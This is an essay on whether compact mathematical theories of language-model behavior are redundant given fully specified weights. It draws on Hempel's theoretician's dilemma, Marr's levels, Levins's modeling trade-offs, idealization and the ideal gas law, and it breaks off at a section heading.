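# Whether formal theories of model behavior add anything when the network itself is fully specified

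## What the weights specify and what a formal theory of behavior is

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. What it does with a given text depends on its *weights*, a very long list of numbers that it acquired in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on any text. Some researchers also write small mathematical theories of how these models behave, such as a formula with two or three adjustable numbers for how quickly a model picks up a pattern from examples. An obvious objection is that such a theory is redundant, because the weights already determine the behavior.

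### From text to probabilities

A network works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with an identification number. The cuts need not follow grammatical boundaries. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. The full set of tokens, called the vocabulary, has a fixed size, typically tens or hundreds of thousands.

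The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, an operation called attention, and then transforms each vector separately. Keller and Eisenmann use the word "bat": its vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and drop the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the network takes the vector at the final position and multiplies it against one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each candidate token i thereby gets a score, zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

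pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

It follows that the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is just the difference between their scores.

The full calculation from tokens to probabilities is one *forward pass*. The architecture sets the order of the operations and the size of each layer, and the weights are the learned numbers used in those operations. Together, the architecture and the weights determine the function from text to probabilities.

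To turn forward passes into text, a separate procedure, the decoder, has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the network again. It usually picks by *sampling*, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes after adjusting them. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of 20 tokens. The weights fix a probability for each of these continuations, but there are far too many to list.

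The randomness can be reproduced. Computers draw from a pseudo-random number generator, which gives the same draws whenever it starts from the same number, called a *seed*. Hydari and Iqbal note that the output stays the same if the weights, the text, the decoding procedure, the state of the generator and the numerical environment are all unchanged.

A network is an exact model of itself, an executable description that reproduces its own computation without error, only under a fixed numerical setup. Computers round, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digit from a + (b + c). *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chips that serve language models change the order of addition depending on how many requests they process together. When the two top tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can swap them. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes, the same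 prompt can therefore give different text even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the top token. The need for a fixed setup is a small qualification for someone who controls the hardware but a larger one for a customer of a commercial service.

### Where the weights come from

A training program sets the weights, rather than an engineer choosing them. A *training run* begins by setting the weights to random numbers. The program then feeds the network a batch of text, checks how much probability the network gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then fine-tune the network, for instance on examples of instructions and good responses, or on human ratings of its answers.

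A training run has its own random seed, separate from the seed used for sampling. The training seed sets the initial weights and typically the order of the training text. Changing only this seed gives different final weights, and therefore a different network in the strict sense, even if the two networks behave much alike.

Neuroscientists have no such list for the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have an almost complete map of its wiring, known as a connectome. Yet *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the relation between wiring, neural activity and behavior in the worm as unresolved. This is partly because a connectome leaves out much of what a network's weights supply. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out in *Connectomes* that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into the strength of their connection,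 and that a wiring map contains neither the chemical state of the brain nor the way connections change with experience. Larger brains are harder still. By their count, the human brain has up to 850,000 times as many neurons as the fruit fly's, which is one of the few brains biologists have mapped whole. Anyone who wants to simulate a nervous system from its wiring has to get the connection strengths from another source, whereas a language model's weights already include them.

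Interpretability is the field that tries to work out how neural networks do what they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it is an empirical science rather than a branch of mathematics, even though the objects it studies are artificial and formal. Its researchers run experiments, form conjectures and refute them. Physicists start from observations and look for the mathematics, whereas interpretability researchers start with an exact mathematical description of every part of a network and have to make observations to understand what the whole does.

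Ayonrinde and Jaburi slightly overstate the case when they call experiments on networks perfectly reproducible, because in practice rounding can make results differ between runs. Their main observation still holds, and Keller and Eisenmann agree that knowing the objective, the training data and the architecture has not allowed anyone to predict many of the abilities that language models turned out to have. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the companies behind many leading systems do not release the weights or training data, which often leaves outsiders with only the behavior to study.

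### A theory with two parameters

A *formal behavioral theory* is a mathematical or computational model with few parameters that gives a network's outputs as a function of stated features of its inputs, training or setting.

The following example is invented, and its numbers come from no experiment. Someone writes a prompt with n film reviews, each followed by the label "plus" or "minus". Most readers would expect the labels to go by praise and blame, but in this prompt they go by length: "plus" for long reviews, "minus" for short ones. The prompt ends with a short, glowing review that has no label yet. Let p be the probability that the model adopts the length rule and answers "minus". The theory is:

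log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bn

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of adopting the rule. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, while log-odds can take any value, so a straight line in log-odds never yields an impossible probability. The scale also suits the network: if "plus" and "minus" take up practically all the probability between them, the log-odds are simply the difference between the two tokens' scores. With a = −4 and b = 0.5 the theory gives these values:

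| Examples in the prompt (n) | Log-odds | Probability of adopting the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | about 2% |
| 4 | −2 | about 12% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | 2 | about 88% |

Each further example multiplies the odds by about 1.65 (e to the power 0.5), and p passes 50% at n = −a/b = 8. A researcher could measure p at four and at eight examples, solve for a and b, and would then have to predict 88% at twelve. If the measured value were 60%, the theory would be wrong, or at least the log-odds would not be linear in n over that whole range.

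Comparing parameter counts alone exaggerates how much simpler the formula is than the network. The formula has two parameters and the network has billions, but the network gives a probability for every token after every text, while the formula predicts only one thing about one kind of prompt. It doesn't predict what the model would write if asked to explain its choice of label.

"Models pick up a rule once they have seen enough examples of it" is a *verbal theory* of the same behavior. It fits the table, but it would fit equally well if p jumped from 2% to 100% at the ninth example, or rose gradually and leveled off at 60%. *From work stress to disease* makes the same criticism of well-known theories in social science. For example, cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people change attitudes that clash with their behavior, but does not specify whether the change happens at a constant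 speed or slows down.

A theory's terms can also change meaning when the theory runs into difficulty. *To Be FAIR* (Van Lissa, Peikert and colleagues, 2026) considers what self-determination theory, an influential account of human motivation, predicts about parents who change a dirty diaper. The theory originally defined intrinsic motivation as doing something for the satisfaction it gives, and by that definition the parents are not intrinsically motivated. By a later, wider definition that counts the need for relatedness, they are. The theory can therefore accommodate either result.

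An equation has less room for this, and writing one down tends to expose hidden choices, as *Modelling decision-making biases* remarks about theories of decision-making. In the invented case, we would have to define n, which the verbal version lets us leave undefined. A long, glowing review gets "plus" under both rules, so it gives the model little evidence about which rule is in force. Perhaps only the reviews on which the rules disagree should count.

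A benchmark score is an average over test items. *Bridging the gap between complexity science and clinical practice* classifies means and correlations as data models, which organize observations, whereas a theory represents whatever gives rise to them. If the invented model is tested equally often at four, eight and twelve examples, it will follow the length rule 50% of the time, but so would a model that ignored the examples and in effect tossed a coin. By this standard, a line fitted to a few measurements is also close to being a data model. It begins to count as a theory when it predicts behavior at values of n that nobody has tried, and it is a better one if there is some reason for the line to be straight.

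Finally, an account of internal circuits describes the parts of the network that produce the behavior. For instance, researchers have found attention components called induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviorally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the numbers the network computes along the way. The log-odds formula has no intermediate steps, so it can be behaviorally faithful at most.

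### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that fully understanding any information-processing device requires answers at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The *computational* level concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds, which is the right operation because shoppers expect the order of the items not to affect the bill and a purchase followed by a refund to come to zero. The *algorithmic* level concerns how the device represents numbers and what procedure it uses to combine them, such as adding decimal digits from the right with a carry. The *implementation* level concerns the physical machinery, such as gears in an old register or transistors in a new one. The same algorithm can run on very different machinery, as when a child adds with a pencil.

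Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels the weights belong to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the matrix multiplications that use them at the implementation level, and Ku and colleagues treat weights and units as the place where a solution is realized. Keller and Eisenmann count the same multiplications as the algorithm and reserve the lowest level for the hardware's logic gates. The disagreement is partly about where to start counting. But Marr's algorithmic level includes what the numbers represent, which a file of weights doesn't specify, so the implementation level seems the better place for weights when thinking about behavior.

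Formal theories of behavior describe a model at a higher level of analysis than its weights. Ku and colleagues begin at the computational level with the training objective, which people understand because they wrote it, and use it to predict behavior. For example, they predict that a model will do better when the correct answer is a common string of text. They also describe work at the algorithmic level that infers a model's procedures from its systematic errors, much as psychologists do with people.

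The same equation can be read as a theory at different levels of analysis. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes this point about formalisms in general, and the invented example illustrates it. Suppose an ideal reasoner weighs two hypotheses, that the labels depend on length and that they depend on praise, and follows each hypothesis as often as it is probable. If every example favors the length rule by the same factor, Bayes' rule gives exactly a + bn, where a is the log-odds of the length rule before any examples and b is the weight of evidence in each one. Read this way, the formula is a computational-level theory that explains why the line is straight. The formula could also be read as an algorithmic claim that the network keeps a running tally and adds 0.5 for each example. Both readings could be true. Measurements of p bear on the first but cannot establish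 the second, because a network could produce the same probabilities without keeping a tally. Finding a tally would require examining the network's internals.

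## The argument that such theories are redundant, premise by premise

The objection that formal theories of behavior are redundant is easier to feel than to turn into an argument. At its strongest, the *redundancy argument* has three premises:

1. The architecture, the weights and the sampling rule fix the probability of every output for every input.
2. A theory of behavior exists to tell people which outputs follow which inputs.
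3. A simpler theory either agrees with the network on every input, and is then superfluous, or disagrees with it on some input, and is then false there.

The conclusion is that a simpler theory adds nothing to the network.

The invented formula for the film-review prompts gives an 88% chance that the model adopts the length rule after twelve examples. If the network also gives 88%, anyone with the network could have found the number by running it. If the network gives 60%, the formula is wrong, because it was meant to describe the network's behavior. Running the network cannot give a wrong answer about the network's own behavior, whereas the only alternatives to a theory of the weather are other theories, all of which may be wrong.

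The argument works only if the sole purpose of a theory is to show people which outputs follow which inputs. Otherwise, a theory could be redundant for that purpose but worth having for another. The claim about the weights must also hold for the behavior people want a theory of.

### Do the weights fix behavior in use?

In a fixed numerical setup, the weights determine the probabilities a network computes from any given input. But people who ask how a model behaves usually have a product in mind, and a product's behavior also depends on the input, which the weights don't determine. A chatbot typically receives a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's words. Two companies can run the same weights with different system prompts and get products that behave quite differently. The input may also include web pages from a search tool or notes from earlier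 conversations, and in a long conversation much of it comes from the user.

The numerical setup can change what a model writes, even without random draws. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment on a large Qwen3 model with public weights. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which removes random draws, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

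The variation in outputs comes from rounding that changes with the number of requests processed together, which depends on how busy the server is. The same set of requests always gives the same outputs, but an individual user can neither see nor control the other requests. Engineers often blame the many processor cores that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because a typical forward pass contains no sum whose order depends on which core finishes first. When the researchers switched to arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 texts came out identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning.

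That was one prompt and one model, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also reports that responses change with the number of requests in a batch and with the number and version of the chips. The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Rounding differences in early tokens can change the rest of the chain and how often the model answers correctly.

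How much this matters depends on what a theory predicts. An exact copy of the weights on another server may fail to reproduce the Feynman text. A prediction about one probability, such as the 88%, would normally still hold, because rounding changes a single probability very little. In this respect, the variation is a bigger problem for the supposedly exact model than for a coarse theory, at least when the network answers straight away.

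A defender of the redundancy argument can reply that the specification should also include the hardware, the arithmetic routines, the other requests, the system prompt, the saved notes and the search results, which together fix the outputs again. The Feynman experiment supports this reply for the arithmetic, and system prompts and saved notes are only text. But nobody has an executable description of the users who will type into a chatbot next month.

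The reply is still right in principle. But much of the argument's appeal came from thinking that we already *have* the exact model, and each item added to the specification makes that less true. If the mere existence of a complete specification were enough to make theories redundant, physics would make meteorology redundant.

Many outsiders do not have the weights either, because the developers keep them private. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, count closed models as a present limitation of research on language models, but not a limitation in principle. Closed weights weaken the redundancy argument less than they seem to, because customers can still run the model by sending it prompts and reading its outputs. But customers don't control the setup, often can't see the probabilities, and have no guarantee that the same model will be available next year.

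The argument is therefore strongest for a developer who has both the weights and the servers to run them. It is weakest for someone who wants to predict a model's behavior before training, because there are no weights to run yet. A defender of the argument would have to appeal to the training code instead.

### Hempel's dilemma

The claim that a theory is useless whether it succeeds or fails has a well-known precedent in the philosophy of science. Scientists often use things nobody can observe directly to get from one observation to another. An astronomer starts from instrument readings, works out masses and velocities, applies the law of gravitation, and predicts new readings. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, asked whether science needs theoretical terms for such unobservable things. If the terms do their job, they establish a definite link between observations, and a law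 that states the link directly could replace them. If they don't, they are useless. Either way they are unnecessary. The behaviorist psychologist B. F. Skinner, whom Hempel quotes, had used this argument to support studying behavior as a direct function of observable conditions, with no inner states in between.

In simple cases the dilemma is sound. A solid body floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's, but specific gravity is just weight divided by volume, so we could drop the term and lose nothing. Hempel also concedes a much broader point, based on the logician William Craig's proof that almost any theory has a counterpart without theoretical terms that permits exactly the same deductions from observations to other observations.

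Hempel answers that the counterpart is a poor substitute. Craig's method turns every observational consequence of the theory into a postulate, in one wording or another, so the list is infinite even when a handful of statements would be enough. Hempel considers such a system unmanageable in practice and less fruitful, because it loses the original theory's power to suggest new research.

The counterpart also cannot support inferences that fall short of proof. Hempel imagines a small theory on which white phosphorus smells of garlic, burns the skin, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and ignites at 30°C. A chemist who finds the first five properties in a sample will conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and expect it to ignite in air above that temperature. But those properties do not prove that the sample is white phosphorus, so the chemist cannot strictly deduce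 that it will ignite. Craig's counterpart preserves only strict deductions, so in this example it makes no empirical claim.

In *On Hempel on Hempel*, Lutz quotes later lectures in which Hempel called the general picture of theories behind his 1958 article misleading. Hempel's complaint that an endless list is no substitute for a short theory seems to hold despite this change of mind.

The redundancy argument has the same form as Hempel's dilemma, with the network in place of Craig's infinite list of postulates. Both are complete, but neither displays the patterns in what it contains. Hempel's objection that the list loses simplicity therefore also applies to the network when we want general statements about its behavior. However, the network is a stronger rival to theory than Craig's list in two ways. It answers a query in seconds, which an infinite list can't do, so Hempel's objection applies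 poorly to single predictions. It also exists before anyone has a theory of it, whereas Craig's method requires the original theory.

The phosphorus example is much less persuasive for someone who has the network, because they can run the prompt with twelve examples instead of inferring the outcome from the results at four and eight. It remains just as persuasive for people without the network, and for questions about other networks.

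Hempel also doesn't help defend theories that are partly false, because he compares only systems that agree on every deduction about observations. A formula with two parameters will almost certainly get something wrong about a network with billions of them, so its defenders have to explain why an *idealization*, a deliberate simplification or falsehood, can still be worth having.

### Three meanings of "adds nothing"

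The conclusion of the redundancy argument can mean that a theory adds no new facts, no new predictions in practice, or no better explanation. Each of these claims needs different support and is open to different replies.

| Conclusion | What it assumes besides fixed outputs | Replies that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts about this network | Nothing | None for this network, but its weights leave open how other models and training runs behave |
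| No new predictions in practice | Someone has the network and can run it on every input that matters | The cost of running it, claims about whole classes of inputs, closed weights, models that do not exist yet |
| No better explanation | A complete specification explains behavior at least as well as anything shorter | Idealization, compression, the needs of human understanding |

Critics of the argument can grant that a theory adds no new facts, since this does little more than restate the claim that the weights fix the outputs. The conclusion is also weak, because a fact can be settled without anyone knowing it. The rules of chess fix whether White can force a win, but nobody knows whether White can. Similarly, a model's weights fix whether some prompt of under a hundred words will make it reveal a secret from its system prompt, but a developer who has the weights may not know whether such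 a prompt exists.

Whether a theory adds predictions in practice depends on the question and on who asks it. A developer who wants to know how the network responds to one prompt with twelve film reviews should run it. But the developer can't run it on every possible prompt with twelve reviews, and could learn something new from a theory that covers them all, if there are grounds to trust the theory beyond the tested prompts.

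Explaining the network's behavior is different from predicting it or saving computing time. A theory could explain the behavior better than the network's full specification does, even if it added no predictions, by identifying which features of the prompt make a difference. A small program that imitated the network could save a lot of computing time without making the behavior any easier to understand.

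### Who holds which part

The writers who come closest to the redundancy argument each accept only part of it, and some are discussing a different subject.

One such view is that a neural network can itself be a theory. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, quotes the computational linguist Marco Baroni, who in 2022 described deep networks as linguistic theories. For Baroni, an untrained architecture is a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars. Once trained on a particular language, the network is a grammar of that language, because it can predict which sentences an idealized speaker would accept. Linehan's essay *Billion-Parameter Theories* (2026) extends the idea beyond linguistics. It treats a language model as a theory of human language use and suggests that theories of an economy or a climate will always be vast, even if the architecture that learns them turns out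 to be compact. Dubova, Ross and colleagues (2025) more cautiously re-examine the scientific preference for simple explanations, given the success of very complex models at tasks such as protein folding and climate forecasting.

Even if Baroni and Linehan are right that a network can be a good theory of language, it isn't necessarily a good theory of itself. Linehan counts a language model as a theory because it is much smaller than what it represents. That reason doesn't apply to the model as a description of its own behavior, because it is no smaller than what it describes.

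Grindrod doubts that language models are theories even of language, and instead treats them as scientific models of a public language. Linguists can study such a model in place of the language, but they still have to construct the theory. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière 2024) also treats the networks as aids to building a theory, because linguists can use them as idealized learners to test ideas about how people acquire language.

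Other writers doubt that simple theories of networks can succeed. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognizing pedestrians in images, it would have been "a solved problem ages ago". They also quote a 2025 article by Hendrycks and Hiscott, who suspect that nobody can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Doubting that a short theory can succeed is different from claiming that a successful one would be redundant.

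Hinton's reasoning is convincing about rules that could perform the network's task, since engineers had looked for such rules for years. A theory of behavior has a narrower aim. The log-odds formula could correctly describe how the model's choice depends on the number of examples, even though it can't be used to label a film review.

Futrell and Mahowald reply to the pessimists that concepts from linguistics have already helped researchers understand language models. One of their examples is the garden-path sentence, which leads a reader to misinterpret it partway through. Their examples, mostly from their own research, show that a concept can guide good experiments, but they don't show that a short quantitative theory predicts the results.

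Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further than Hinton and claims that a manageable theory of a large network is impossible. Any theory of one would be a "vast, unstructured catalogue of facts", each giving the strength of one connection, and getting a prediction from it would require running the network. Worden compares the network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that it gets those 120 multiplications right, and it might fail on the next one. He concludes that no one can show a large network to be safe by testing it, so engineers should enclose it in a guardrail that they do understand. Worden badly wants a theory but believes nobody can have one, which is nearly the opposite of thinking theories redundant.

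The inference from the catalogue to impossibility is weak. Worden is probably right that a complete description of a network cannot be short, but a partial one might be. If every entry in the lookup table is correct, then "it returns the product of the two numbers" is a short, true theory of the program, however little structure there is in how it stores its answers. We lack evidence for that theory, but with a trained network we have at least some evidence to start from, since the developers know what they trained it to do. Worden also argues that an arbitrarily small change to the input might completely change the output. That is possible, but experiments can measure how often it happens and for which behaviors.

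Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, addresses the redundancy objection. A language model is at its core a large matrix of numbers, and researchers know every number in a public model, so it may seem odd to call the model a black box. Trott replies that researchers can use the weights to compute how the model responds to a particular input, but the weights alone don't show how it responds to a class of inputs. For example, researchers can compute that a model ranks "sugar" above "salt" and "salt" above "soap" after "I like my coffee with cream and", but that result alone doesn't reveal any principle that would apply to other sentences. Trott sees explanations as a form of compression and argues that a map that reproduced its territory atom by atom would be useless.

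This directly contradicts the claim that theories exist only to predict which output follows each input. If Trott is right about explanation, the fact that the weights are complete is no reason to think they explain behavior well. But this answer depends on the behavior being compressible, and Worden would say it isn't.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) regard the complete specification of the training process as an advantage for theorists. The architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and researchers can record every weight and intermediate value, so experiments are unusually easy to design and repeat. They describe the obstacle as "not opacity, but complexity".

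Publishing a network's weights reveals its workings, but if the difficulty is that too many parts interact, researchers still have to explain what they can now see. Simon and colleagues believe that simple regularities underlie this complexity, though they admit that the training data have so far defied simple description. They also seek to predict coarse statistics of learning, such as a network's overall performance, rather than what a finished model will write in reply to a given prompt. Researchers need experiments to find out whether the behavior of finished models has equally simple regularities, because they can't settle this just by having all the weights.

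## What a simplified model is for when an exact one exists

Under premise 3 of the redundancy argument, any disagreement with the network counts against a simpler theory. Scientists have long defended using false models, but mostly for systems that nobody can specify exactly, such as animal populations. Some of their reasons don't apply to a network whose exact weights are available.

### The cat, the map and Bonini's paradox

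In *The Role of Models in Science* (1945), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished formal models, which describe an idealized situation in symbols, from material models, which are physical stand-ins such as laboratory animals. They wrote that the best material model of a cat "is another, or preferably the same, cat". *Advancing One Health Toxicology Through the Common Carp (Cyprinus carpio) Model* adds that it should also be the same cat at the same time, because animals change with age and season. A saved network doesn't age, so a copy of its weights matches the original about as closely as any model in science matches its subject.

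The remark supports the redundancy argument if the aim is to find out what this particular cat will do, but it doesn't show that anyone is better off with a simpler model. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), an article on interpreting the performance of AI systems, uses the cat to argue for simplified proxies, on the grounds that nobody can build an exact replica of a natural system. That reason doesn't apply to a network, which anyone can replicate by copying a file.

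Which model is best depends on the question. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1965 that, for a given observer, A is a model of B to the extent that the observer can use A to answer questions of interest about B (quoted in Podnieks 2018, *Philosophy of Modeling*). By this definition, a network is an excellent model of itself for questions about single prompts, but possibly a poor one for questions about what all its responses have in common.

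Simon and colleagues use the image of a map on the scale of one to one to explain why a theory of deep learning should leave out detail. Lewis Carroll imagined such a map in a novel of 1893, and Jorge Luis Borges did so in a very short story of 1946. In Carroll's novel, farmers complain that the map would shut out the sun, so the country serves as its own map. In Borges's story, later generations abandon the map to decay.

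These maps are impractical because of their size, which wouldn't be a problem on a phone. A full-scale phone map with a search box would be more useful than a paper map. A network that responds to prompts in seconds resembles the phone map, but it doesn't come with a simplified version. The phone can zoom out to a simplified map because programmers wrote rules about which roads to drop when the whole country fills the screen.

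Bonini's paradox is the observation that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. It is named after Charles Bonini, who published a computer simulation of a business firm in 1963. This tendency has exceptions. For example, astronomers found the orbit of Uranus easier to understand after they added Neptune to their model.

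Someone who accepts premise 3 can agree with all of this and still say that short, false models are merely convenient. A better reply would give a case where a false assumption doesn't make the answer worse, or even helps us learn something.

### Levins's trade-off

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins began with what he called the naive, brute-force approach to modeling an ecosystem, which would take perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags. He objected that biologists would need a lifetime to measure some of the parameters, that the computers of the day couldn't solve the equations, and that even a solution "would have no meaning for us".

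Two of these objections fail for a network, because we know every parameter exactly and computers routinely run the equations. The only remaining objection, about meaning, concerns what people can understand.

Levins's more general claim was that biologists cannot maximize generality, realism and precision together in a manageable model, so they sacrifice one of them. His strategies have rough counterparts for the invented film-review prompts:

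| Sacrifice | Levins's example | Counterpart for the film-review prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Fishery models with parameters measured for a particular situation | Running one network on the prompts |
| Realism | Predator-prey equations without time lags | The formula a + bn, with new values of a and b for each network |
| Precision | Graphical models that predict only inequalities | "More examples never make the length rule less likely" |

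Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, denied that the trade-off between generality, realism and precision is necessary. If we add a term to an equation and allow its coefficient to be zero, the new equation covers every case the old one did and represents one more factor. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) replies that Levins was describing a practical limit on working scientists. On that reading, better computers can loosen the trade-off, and for language models they largely have. Anyone with a network's weights has a model of it that is both realistic and precise, but not general, because it describes only that network.

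Levins also explained when a false assumption is legitimate. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, although they knew that environments vary. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effects will lie between those of constant selection at 0.001 and constant selection at 0.01. If evolution happens in both constant cases, it also happens in the variable one. The false assumption therefore gives the right answer, and the calculation shows that the variation does not matter to the question.

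When no such argument was available, as is often the case, Levins recommended using several models that make different simplifications and trusting a result they all share. He called such a result a robust theorem and summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he used three models to derive the result that species evolve broad niches in uncertain environments. Two of them leave out genetics and are used to calculate which population would do best, so he checked the result with a third that includes a simple genetic system.

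A result that fails this test is that populations which can grow faster will be smaller on average. It follows from the logistic equation, in which x is the population, r its maximum growth rate and K the number the environment can support:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

When K varies, a high r makes the population recover faster after K rises, but also crash faster after K falls. Levins doubted that anyone had meant r to govern crashes. If predators also remove a constant fraction p of the population, we subtract px from the right-hand side. For constant K and r larger than p, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, it settles at 500 when r = 0.2 and at 800 when r = 0.5. Faster growth now leads to a larger population, so the original result depended on a detail of the equation.

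Orzack and Sober criticized this method too, because several false models can agree on something false. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), a defense of Levins by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, treats the justification for using multiple idealized models as the core of Levins's article. Researchers studying a network don't have to rely on agreement among idealized models. They can compare each one with the network itself, which makes the simplified models safer to use.

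### Weisberg's three kinds of idealization

In his last major paper, Alan Turing called his model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification" (quoted in *Paths Not Taken*, 2025). Scientists idealize for different reasons, which Weisberg classified in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007).

Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that three kinds of idealization each have their own justification. *Galilean* idealization makes a problem easier to solve. For example, a physicist ignores air resistance to calculate how a ball falls, and adds it back when better methods arrive. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin required that scientists be able to replace such idealizations, at least in principle. *Minimalist* idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon,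 and scientists don't intend to restore the rest. *Multiple-models* idealization uses several incompatible models of one system because none of them serves every purpose, as when weather forecasters compare the output of different simulations.

Premise 3 is mostly right about Galilean idealization. Once somebody can do a calculation, a formula that served as a stopgap for it is useful only for saving time. Minimalist idealization still has a purpose when an exact model exists, because a complete list of factors doesn't show which of them matter. Multiple models also remain useful if people have several kinds of question about a network, as they usually do.

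Scientists can justify an idealized model without being able to turn it fully back into the exact one, as *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) argues from examples in physics. For a formula about film reviews, it might be enough to test whether the predicted probabilities hold when the topic and wording of the reviews change.

### The gas laws

A gas shows how a law can leave out nearly everything and still be accurate. Take one mole of carbon dioxide, 44 grams. It contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and even if we treat them as points we need six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. Molecular mechanics works with all of these numbers. The ideal gas law needs only the amount of gas n, the volume V and the temperature T to give the pressure P, with R as a constant:

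PV = nRT

The link between the two descriptions takes a few lines. Consider N molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that moves toward a wall at speed u bounces off it, transfers momentum 2mu, and returns after a time 2L/u, so on average it exerts a force of mu²/L. We add up the forces from all the molecules and divide by the wall's area, L². On average a third of the squared speed v² belongs to motion toward and away from this wall, which gives

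PV = Nm⟨v²⟩/3

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed. Temperature is proportional to the average energy of motion, so the right-hand side depends only on the number of molecules and the temperature. Two samples can differ in the position and velocity of every molecule and still have the same pressure.

The derivation assumes that molecules never collide with each other, although each molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second. Collisions redistribute momentum and energy among the molecules without changing the totals, so they don't affect the pressure. Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that this kind of false assumption, called a minimalist idealization, is useful because leaving collisions out shows that they make no difference.

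The law fails when the gas is dense. At 27°C it gives one mole of carbon dioxide a pressure of about 1 bar in 25 liters, which is right to within about half a percent. In a tenth of a liter it gives about 249 bar, whereas the real pressure is about 67 bar, because part of the gas has turned to liquid. The law treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. Johannes van der Waals corrected both assumptions in 1873:

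(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a represents the attraction between molecules and b the space they take up. The ideal law also fails for very small samples, since random fluctuations are roughly ten percent in a sample of a hundred molecules. It also fails inside a shock wave, where the gas has no single temperature. Knowledge of molecules explains all of these failures. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to be similarly explicit about where it breaks down.

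Someone with the position and velocity of every molecule, and a computer that could follow them all, could calculate the pressure of this sample without the gas law. But they wouldn't know that almost any other arrangement at the same temperature gives the same pressure. To learn that, they would have to run many arrangements or prove it, and either way they would have found the gas law.

The example shows that a short law can coexist with an exact description, but not that networks have such laws. Gas molecules of one kind are interchangeable, and the law depends on averaging over enormous numbers of them. Training gives each weight in a network its own value, and shuffling the weights at random would make the network produce nonsense. Simon and colleagues list Boyle's law, which says that pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature, as a counterpart to neural scaling laws,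 which relate a network's average prediction error to its size and the amount of training. The comparison is most natural for quantities that are themselves averages. Whether a model adopts a labeling rule in one kind of prompt could depend on a few particular components.

### Proportional causes

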